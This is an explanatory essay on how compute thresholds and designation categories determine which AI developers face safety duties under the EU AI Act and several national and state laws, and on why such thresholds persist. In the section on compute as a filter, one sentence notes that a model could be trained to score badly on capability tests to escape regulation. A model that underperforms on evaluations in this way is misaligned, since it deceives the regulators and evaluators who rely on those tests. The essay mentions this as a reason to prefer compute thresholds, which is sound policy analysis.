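# How Designation Categories and Compute Thresholds Decide Which AI Developers Face Safety Oversight

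## What are designation categories and compute thresholds, and when is one sticky?

A designation category is a legal class of firms or products subject to duties that don't apply to others. Laws on advanced artificial intelligence use these categories to decide which developers must publish safety plans, test their models or report serious incidents. Most of these laws sort developers by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a duty applies. Legislatures can set the threshold and the duty separately, so the same threshold can trigger a light duty or a heavy one.

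If a law had no trigger, it would impose the same duties on everyone who trains a model. A student with a small model on a laptop would owe the same risk assessment as a company with a hundred thousand chips, and the regulator would have to read both. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote to inform the state's lawmakers, treats this as a problem of proportion and notes that thresholds are common in other fields. American labour law, for instance, exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping.

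A legislature could also tell officials to oversee "dangerous" models and let them decide which models qualify. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes the same choice in traffic law. A police officer can enforce a limit of 55 miles per hour, or she can be told to "ensure safe driving" and use her judgement. Judgement can fit each case better, but the driver learns what the law required only afterwards. Parchomovsky and Stein (2015), in *Catalogs*, treat this as the main difference between rules and open-ended standards. People can work out in advance what a rule permits, while a court or agency settles the meaning of a standard after the event. This difference matters a lot to a developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run.

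### Labels, thresholds and designations

"Frontier lab" and "frontier model" began as informal labels for the most advanced developers and models of the time. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven frontier models in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. That list changes when a developer releases something better and people start to talk about it, without anyone having to amend anything.

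A developer can determine whether its model exceeds a numerical threshold by calculating the compute used in training, so no official has to make a judgment. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. Because California's law gives "frontier" a fixed meaning, it can exclude a model that everyone in the industry calls frontier and still cover an outdated one.

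A discretionary designation is an official's decision to place a particular firm or model in a category. The European Commission can designate a model below its 10^25 threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The Commission may consider factors such as the size of the training data, test results and the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models below the threshold that may warrant designation. Sexton notes that California and New York have no explicit equivalent. Crossing the European threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest.

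### How to count training compute

Compute is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed.

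For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the factor of six. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for these models P counts only the active parameters.

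Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than twice the EU threshold and less than a quarter of California's. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, the developer would need about 83 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, would use 1.2 × 10^26 operations on the original 20 trillion tokens and cross both thresholds. If only 200 billion of its trillion parameters were active for each token, the total would again be 2.4 × 10^25.

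The formula leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6 per cent.

The other method multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Meta used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. If each chip achieved half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, a cluster of that size would train the example model in about 34 days.

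The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, provided that the estimate is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. For the example model, any figure within that margin, from 1.7 to 3.1 × 10^25, gives the same legal result. But if a developer's estimate is 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be above or below the EU threshold.

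Researchers and regulators also disagree about what belongs in the total. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, the long main run on general data, partly because later refinement usually added around 1 per cent. A year later, Erben and colleagues estimated that the later stages made up roughly a fifth of the total for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning. The Commission's guidelines include the later stages and the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer threw away. They exclude failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of the "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from.

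### The case for compute as a first filter

The best argument for using compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, because they plan large runs carefully and can work out the total from the design. A regulator who wants a developer to guard a model against theft during training needs to know by then whether the model will be in scope. Developers can't test what a model can do until it exists, and the number of users is unknown until after release.

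Capability tests have other weaknesses as triggers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that no standard set of tests exists, that failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove its absence, and that a developer could train a model to score badly on a test to avoid regulation. A compute threshold is harder to evade because training with less compute generally produces a weaker model. This holds only while methods stay the same, and they keep improving.

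Compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold keeps small developers out of scope without a separate exemption. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Those prices fall over time, so a fixed threshold gradually brings in less wealthy developers.

Heim and Koessler also list outside verification as an advantage, since cloud companies can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model. But for now the law depends mostly on developers' own calculations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check reported compute or confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

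The deeper difficulty is that compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler describe three links. More compute lowers a model's "loss", the error in its predictions, fairly regularly. Lower loss tends to bring new abilities, though these can arrive in jumps. Greater ability tends to bring greater risk, but risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Each link loses some information. If, to use invented numbers, each link had a correlation of 0.8 and their errors were unrelated, compute and risk would correlate at about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

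Small specialised models can be dangerous even though they use little compute. The Institute for Law and AI article cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers used to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. A compute threshold meant for large general-purpose models would not cover a tool like this.

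Heim and Koessler accept all this and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They propose making the weight of each duty depend on how well the measure tracks risk. Crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should then determine which costly safeguards a developer needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is less favorable to compute but reaches a similar conclusion. It says that if lawmakers use compute at all, it may work best as an easy initial screen, and never alone. Even the European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Slaughter and May. The dispute is therefore over how often a filter can be wrong before its errors outweigh its ease of use, since hardly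 anyone defends compute as a measure of danger.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A filter can cover cases it should leave out and miss cases it should catch. Schauer's example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. The rule is over-inclusive because it bars careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless forty-year-olds drive. Raising the age to twenty-one would stop some bad drivers but also a great many good ones. Compute thresholds involve the same tradeoff, since a low threshold covers many harmless models and a high one misses some dangerous ones.

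This kind of misfit does not prove that a rule is bad. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue in *Regulation by generalization* that regulation cannot do without imperfect indicators. For example, carrying cash is legal and many people who carry large sums are innocent, but anyone who takes more than $10,000 in cash into or out of the United States must report it, because such travellers are much more likely than others to be laundering money or trafficking drugs. The parallel with compute is fairly close, since a large training run is also lawful in itself and the first requirement after crossing the threshold is often to file a report. The parallel is weaker where the law also requires expensive safeguards based on compute alone.

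### Three tests of stickiness

Schauer calls rules "entrenched" generalisations, by which he means that officials follow them even where they miss their purpose. The officer who tickets a perfectly safe driver at 56 miles per hour is applying an entrenched rule. All rules are entrenched in this sense, so the word cannot settle whether a particular rule has lasted too long. For that a separate idea is needed. A category is sticky if it meets all three of these tests:

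1. The category has outlived its original justification.
2. Its own use helps to keep it alive.
3. Sound reasons for keeping it, such as legal certainty, do not fully explain its survival.

The handshake is a simple example of a practice that has outlived its justification. By the usual account, which the economist David (1994) repeats, people held out an open hand to show a stranger that they carried no weapon. Hardly anyone needs that reassurance now, but the custom continues. Applying the test to a law requires knowing exactly what its justification was. Lawmakers adopted compute thresholds to identify, early and cheaply, the models most likely to have dangerous capabilities. A threshold would therefore meet the test if it no longer separated the most capable models from the rest. Evidence that it covers some harmless models is not enough, because its supporters expected that from the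 start.

Railways show how a standard can persist through use. The entry *Path Dependence* in EH.net's encyclopedia of economic history notes that none of the equipment built for George Stephenson's original track width in the early nineteenth century is still running, yet the width remains standard. Track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever is still in service. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen (2003) draws on the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe for the general point that the causes that create an institution may differ from those that sustain it. A good reason for choosing a compute threshold in 2023 therefore does not explain why it is still in place in 2026.

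Something similar may be happening in AI law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as having "emerged as a standard" for extra scrutiny. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that all existing threshold regimes count training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference, the computing a finished model uses when it runs. Later legislatures may have copied earlier ones because a shared number was convenient, which would be self-reinforcement, or they may have reached the same view from the same evidence. To tell which, one would have to know why each legislature chose as it did.

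The railway gauge meets the first two tests but probably fails the third, because trains need to run on the track that exists, which is a good reason to leave the gauge alone. For compute thresholds, the best innocent explanation is legal certainty, since developers plan around a known number and changing it every few months would defeat its purpose. But this is mainly a reason to have some fixed number rather than any particular one. A legislature that announced a new threshold a year ahead would keep most of the benefit. The third test therefore depends on whether a better arrangement was available and worth switching to, and whether the people able to adopt it kept the old one anyway.

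A compute threshold can also be sticky in two ways, since the number and the metric can each be hard to change. A legislature might raise its threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 and still be unable to replace compute as the measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls for ways to change both. A law that provides only for changing the number leaves out the metric, which is harder to change.

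## Which AI developers do the laws cover, and where did their numbers come from?

Five laws now impose safety duties specifically on developers of advanced AI: the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and South Korea's AI Basic Act. California, New York and South Korea set their compute thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The laws also differ on whether revenue matters, who decides whether a developer is covered, and whether the developer can object.

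### The European Union

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page lists the duties in each tier. Every company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market (a "provider") must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page.

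Under the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes this of any model above the threshold of 10^25 operations. A model below the threshold can still meet the capability test, even if the Commission never designates it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must itself notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the two weeks can begin before the model exists. For example, a company that schedules a run of 3 × 10^25 operations already knows that it will cross the threshold.

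The provider can send a rebuttal with its notification, but it must show that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission rejects arguments that lack enough support. Under Article 52, only providers whose models the Commission designated by its own decision can request a reassessment, after six months and with new reasons. A provider that crossed the compute threshold and failed with its rebuttal has no such right and would have to go to the EU courts.

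The Commission's guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) becomes a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If the original took 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 8 × 10^24. For models with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields, a company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of 10^25 instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The rule exempts nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, but it also exempts a company that uses a little extra training to make a model much better at something dangerous.

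The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, it can demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a provider can be fined just for giving a misleading answer to a request for information. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers on 24 August, with additional questions for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

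Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or announced that it has accepted a rebuttal, though it may have accepted one privately. Without the list, outsiders have to rely on estimates such as one Rijo cites from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 operations in June 2025.

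The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is also undeveloped. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on an internal document in which the Commission had lowered the priority of rules on the designation criteria. For now, the Commission has only the broad criteria in an annex to the Act. Applying the threshold itself depends on what companies report. In November, several civil society groups called on EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

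### The American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers any developer that fits its definitions. It has no notification procedure, and no official designates developers. If a developer and the state disagree about whether the developer is covered, they would settle the dispute in a lawsuit to collect the law's civil penalty, which only the Attorney General can bring. A developer can't get an exemption by showing that its model is harmless, though in the EU this is possible in principle.

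The definitions create two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that a rich company controls therefore counts as large.

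Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must not retaliate against safety staff who raise concerns. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

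The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer still breaks the law if it fails to publish its report or disclose an incident, and its employees can sue over retaliation.

California and the EU treat companies that modify models differently. California's 10^26 total includes the original training run, so a slightly modified version of a frontier model is still a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. On a natural reading, a start-up that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute is not a frontier developer, however much it changes the model's behaviour.

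The bill was once broader. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the concessions that the bill's supporters made to opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. The analysis lists no change to the 10^26 figure.

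New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Rijo reports that the amended version, signed in March 2026, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act*, an article in The Paypers (November 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Unlike California, New York has a registration system for large developers, so the state will have a record of which developers consider themselves covered.

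Illinois imposes heavier duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups its law, SB 315, with those of California and New York because all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. But Illinois will also require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California's legislators had dropped an audit requirement to pass their bill, and less than a year later Illinois imposed one on a category with the same name. Companies that accept a category because its duties are light may later face heavier ones.

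### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The Act leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations, so the government can change the number without a vote in the legislature. Developers above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties apply regardless of a developer's revenue. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, a small sum for any company that can afford a training run of that size.

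### Four invented developers

The table shows the combined effect of these rules by applying the EU and California tests to four invented developers. Developer D's model is general-purpose but is better at hacking than any other model on the market.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Training compute | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk, full duties | Large frontier developer, full duties |
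| B | $20 billion | 6 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk, full duties | Not covered |
| C | $80 million | 2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk, full duties | Frontier developer, basic duties |
| D | $2 billion | 5 × 10^24 | Basic duties, unless its capabilities qualify or the Commission designates it | Not covered |

A is the company that lawmakers in both places had in mind, but its maximum fine is much larger in the EU. There it is 3 per cent of A's $20 billion revenue, or $600 million, while in California it is $1 million per violation, or 0.005 per cent of revenue. California's law covers even A only in part, because the duty to report incidents applies only to frontier models. If a smaller A model, trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, caused a serious incident, the law would encourage A to report it but not require it to.

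B is as rich as A but has no obligations in California. Training its model took 6 × 10^25 operations, which is six times the EU threshold and 60 per cent of California's. If B put another 5 × 10^25 operations into improving that model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and B would move directly into the top tier. Training a second, separate model with 6 × 10^25 operations would not have this effect, because the threshold applies to each model, not to the company's total.

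At the price Heim and Koessler estimated, renting the chips for C's model would cost about $140 million, well over C's annual revenue, so C must be relying on investors' money. EU law is much stricter on C than California law is. The EU category has no revenue test, so C owes the same duties as A, and its maximum fine would be €15 million, roughly a fifth of its revenue. In California, C owes only the basic duties, without the civil penalty, and its revenue could grow sixfold before that changed. California's lighter treatment makes sense if the aim is to protect small companies from paperwork, but less sense if the aim is to control dangerous models, because C's model used exactly as much compute as A's.

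D is the hardest case. Its model used half as much compute as the EU threshold and a twentieth as much as California's. No California official can bring D into scope. Legislators acknowledged this gap in the findings at the start of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation might then be needed.

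EU law could cover D in two ways. D's model may meet the capability test directly, in which case D has to notify the Commission without being asked. But the test compares a model with the most advanced general-purpose models, and it is unclear whether a model that leads in hacking and trails in everything else would meet it. D would probably decide that its model didn't. The compute threshold leaves a company less room to interpret the rule in its own favor.

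The other way is designation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* page reproduces the criteria that the Commission must consider, which include test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. None of them mentions hacking or any other specific danger, although the Commission could take hacking tests into account. Under one criterion, the law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. With $2 billion in revenue, D could easily have that many, so the Commission might find it simpler to designate D because its model is popular than because it is dangerous.

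### How "frontier" became a legal term

The word "frontier" entered AI policy in 2023 with a definition based on danger. According to Rijo, *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July by Anderljung and colleagues, applied the term to very capable general-purpose models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put the public at grave risk. D's model might well fit that definition. An appendix discussed how a regulator could turn the definition into a rule, and gave 10^26 operations as an example of a simple cut-off.

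Twenty days after the paper appeared, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least a year, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. D's model would probably qualify here too, because of its hacking skills. The definition doesn't need regular updating, because each year's models are compared with the best from the year before.

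SB 53 uses "frontier" for a model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, and by that definition D's model is not a frontier model. Each change of meaning had a practical reason. A regulator can't enforce "could possess dangerous capabilities" without a way to test for them, and a company can't know before training how its model will compare with rivals' models. But anyone who reads that a state regulates "frontier AI" may reasonably assume that it regulates the most dangerous models, as the word implied in 2023.

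### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The two numbers first appeared in official documents within about six weeks of each other in late 2023. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations. In December, EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act that included the 10^25 threshold.

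The numbers differ because the EU and the US set them for different purposes. The EU wanted to regulate the best models that already existed. The first model that Epoch counts above 10^25 is OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the Commission said at the time that the threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The American order was meant to give the government warning of the models that came next. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a company would have needed about five times as much compute to cross the American threshold, and no publicly known model had crossed it.

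Both numbers were also meant to be provisional. The executive order applied 10^26 only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. The AI Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" to be adjusted as technology changes. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, but the text in force since July 2026 still has the original figure.

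President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, ending its 10^26 reporting duty. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, had already used the same number, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The two tests were fairly close, since $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have exempted larger and larger runs, partly offsetting the tendency of a fixed compute threshold to bring in less wealthy developers.

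Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. One reason he gave was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and so also misses those smaller models. The bills differ mainly in what they require of developers. SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and to be able to shut a model down, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish plans and report incidents. Newsom's objection still applies to SB 53, but with less force, because exempting a dangerous model from lighter duties does less harm.

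### Copying for consistency, or from habit?

California almost certainly copied the number from the executive order, since both the order and SB 53 use the phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, and including them stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by training with a different kind of arithmetic.

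The usual defence of copying is that consistent laws save money for companies operating in several places, because they can make one calculation and follow one set of definitions. This is a good explanation for New York. The legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that relied on what developers spent on compute. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments to bring the law closer to California's, including replacing the spending test with California's revenue test. When she signed it in December 2025, she said it would create a unified benchmark among leading technology states.

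Consistency explains California's own choice less well. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the executive order had been revoked for eight months and no other American state had a compute threshold in force. The important law in force was the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply the month before. A legislature that wanted to match existing law would have chosen the AI Act's 10^25, but California used the threshold from the revoked order and its own vetoed bill.

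The legislators had a good reason besides habit to choose 10^26. They wrote that they wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and 10^26 suited that purpose better than 10^25. Epoch had already counted 33 models at or above 10^25, and Rijo notes that far fewer are above 10^26. California also left out part of the executive order, which had a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. SB 53 has no equivalent. If the drafters had simply been following a template, they would probably have kept that threshold. Omitting it also made the law worse at catching small, specialised models, which was the weakness Newsom had complained about.

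The compute threshold seems to have caused surprisingly little dispute. During negotiations, the revenue threshold rose fivefold and the maximum penalty fell by 90%, but the compute threshold stayed at 10^26. Perhaps everyone thought it was right, or perhaps the companies chose to bargain over the duties instead because few models crossed the threshold. Either way, the executive order had introduced the figure as a stopgap, and it became permanent law with little sign that anyone had recalculated it.

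The 10^26 threshold seems to have survived for different reasons at different times. California inherited it and had a plausible use for it, and New York adopted it largely to match California. South Korea's reasons are harder to judge. Matching the American figure would have been convenient because the largest models come mostly from American companies, but a government that wanted to exempt nearly all its own developers might have picked the same number. As more places use 10^26, the case for consistency grows, so a series of reasonable decisions can keep the threshold in place even if nobody has checked whether it still identifies the right models.

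### Federal bills

Congress may soon add to these laws. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require testing of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026.

*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, before its revision in November 2026. The bill's initial threshold is also 10^26 operations, though officials could adjust it by rule. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as in California. The very largest would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess them continually. An under secretary in the Department of Commerce would write the detailed rules, license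 the assessors and review incident reports. Unlike California, the federal government would then have an official with power over the category.

The bill is not yet law. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of that Congress, which they won in November partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Restrepo writes that the largest unresolved question is whether a national standard should override the state laws.

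If Congress left the state laws in place, a federal threshold of 10^26 would still affect them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must align them with any federal definition as far as the state law's purposes allow. California took its number from a federal order that is no longer in force. If Congress enacts the same number, the department will have a legal reason to recommend keeping it.

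## Why do classifications persist and change the things they classify?

The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the executive order that introduced it ended, and legislatures later adopted it for their own reasons. Political scientists and sociologists have studied similar histories in other fields for decades. Some explain why a category is hard to remove once people rely on it. Others explain how a category changes the people and organisations inside it, so that it fits them better or worse. None of this work concerns AI, so it can suggest what might happen to compute thresholds but can't show that it is happening. These explanations are useful here only if evidence from AI law could prove them wrong.

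### Why early choices are hard to reverse

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) defines a path-dependent process as one with "increasing returns", meaning that each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more attractive. Many social scientists use the term more loosely, without explaining what they mean.

The standard illustration is an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The share of red balls eventually settles, but nobody can predict where. The first draw changes that share by about 17 percentage points and the hundredth by less than one, so early draws affect the final share far more than late ones.

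Legislatures have a reason to use the same test as other states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four states use a compute threshold. Each gets a benefit of 6 from it, plus 2 for every other state using it, for a total of 12. A better test would give each state 10, plus 2 for every other state using that test. A state that switched alone would drop from 12 to 10, so each legislature is right to keep the old test as long as the others do. The old test therefore persists, even though each state would get 16 if all four switched together.

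Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes his four reasons: politics depends on collective action, it is dense with institutions, people with authority can use it to gain more power, and it is complex and opaque. All four have plausible counterparts in AI law. The states in the example need to act together to reach 16. Laws refer to one another; for example, California's Department of Technology has to align its recommended definitions with any federal ones. Companies that benefit from a threshold can lobby to keep it. It is also hard to tell whether a threshold has prevented any harm, so a bad one may go unnoticed.

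Pierson argues that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse once governments have begun them. If AI thresholds work this way, each law that uses 10^26 makes the next more likely to use it, and officials will keep the number even after they accept that it is out of date. It would count against this explanation if one state adopted a different test and neither developers nor other states had much trouble with it. New York nearly adopted a different test, based on spending, before Governor Hochul brought the bill into line with California's law. Her change fits Pierson's account, though she may simply have thought California's test was better.

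How easily a rule can be reversed also depends on its legal form. President Trump ended the federal reporting duty in a day because it rested on an executive order, while California would need a new statute to change its threshold. South Korea's government can change its threshold by decree. If it still keeps an outdated threshold for as long as California does, the difficulty of passing laws can't be the main reason outdated thresholds persist.

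### Categories in forms and records

Categories can also persist for more mundane reasons. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) studies classifications as part of everyday administration. Its cases include a seventeenth-century table that listed "frighted" as a cause of death, the racial categories of apartheid South Africa, and the International Classification of Diseases, which health authorities use to record illnesses and deaths.

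Once an office puts a category on a form, its staff learn to apply it and other offices build their own records on the results. Changing the category later means changing the form, retraining the staff and revising those records, and the new records may no longer be comparable with the old ones. This can take decades. The World Health Organization endorsed the tenth edition of its disease classification in 1990, but American hospitals and insurers billed with codes based on the ninth until October 2015. The switch was delayed because it meant replacing software and retraining staff throughout the health system.

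Compute thresholds are printed in the laws, and specialists argue about them all the time. Bowker and Star also describe classifications as "ordinarily invisible", because people who use them every day stop noticing them, and that description fits the thresholds poorly. The rules for applying the thresholds are easier to overlook. For example, the EU has a fallback figure, a third of 10^25, for companies that modify a model without knowing its original compute. If the Commission raised the threshold, it would have to reconsider that figure too, and developers would have to rewrite any contracts and internal procedures that relied on it.

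A category also affects what an official can learn. Bowker and Star's book, as quoted by the information architect Peter Morville, warns that every category favours one point of view and silences another, which they consider unavoidable but dangerous. California requires incident reports only for frontier models, so the reports would look much the same even if smaller models caused just as many incidents. An official who saw frontier models in nearly all the reports might mistake this for evidence that the law covers the right models.

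On this account, a threshold will become harder to replace with each year of use, and officials will spend more of their time on how to count compute and less on whether to count it. A regulator could disprove this by switching to another measure after several years and finding that companies adapted within a few months at little cost. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, so officials and developers have had little time to build routines around them. If Bowker and Star are right, lawmakers can change the measure more easily now than they could later.

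### When people respond to a label

Unlike a virus, a patient can be affected by a medical classification such as a diagnosis. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes a "looping effect" in which people change in response to a classification until it no longer fits them and experts have to revise it.

His main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people developed the symptoms. The first patients had two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added the new symptoms to the standard description, and therapists encouraged patients to find more personalities. Talk shows, conferences and training weekends spread the idea. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder. They stopped expecting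 wholly distinct personalities, and patients stopped showing them.

Hacking distinguishes between a kind of person existing and people being able to think of themselves as that kind of person and live as one. He thinks there were surely people with high-functioning autism before 1950, but they could not understand themselves or live in that way until experts had named it. The same distinction applies to AI companies. Some were training the most advanced models of their time well before 2023, but a company could not yet present itself as a "frontier developer", with a published safety framework and a seat in an industry forum with "frontier" in its name.

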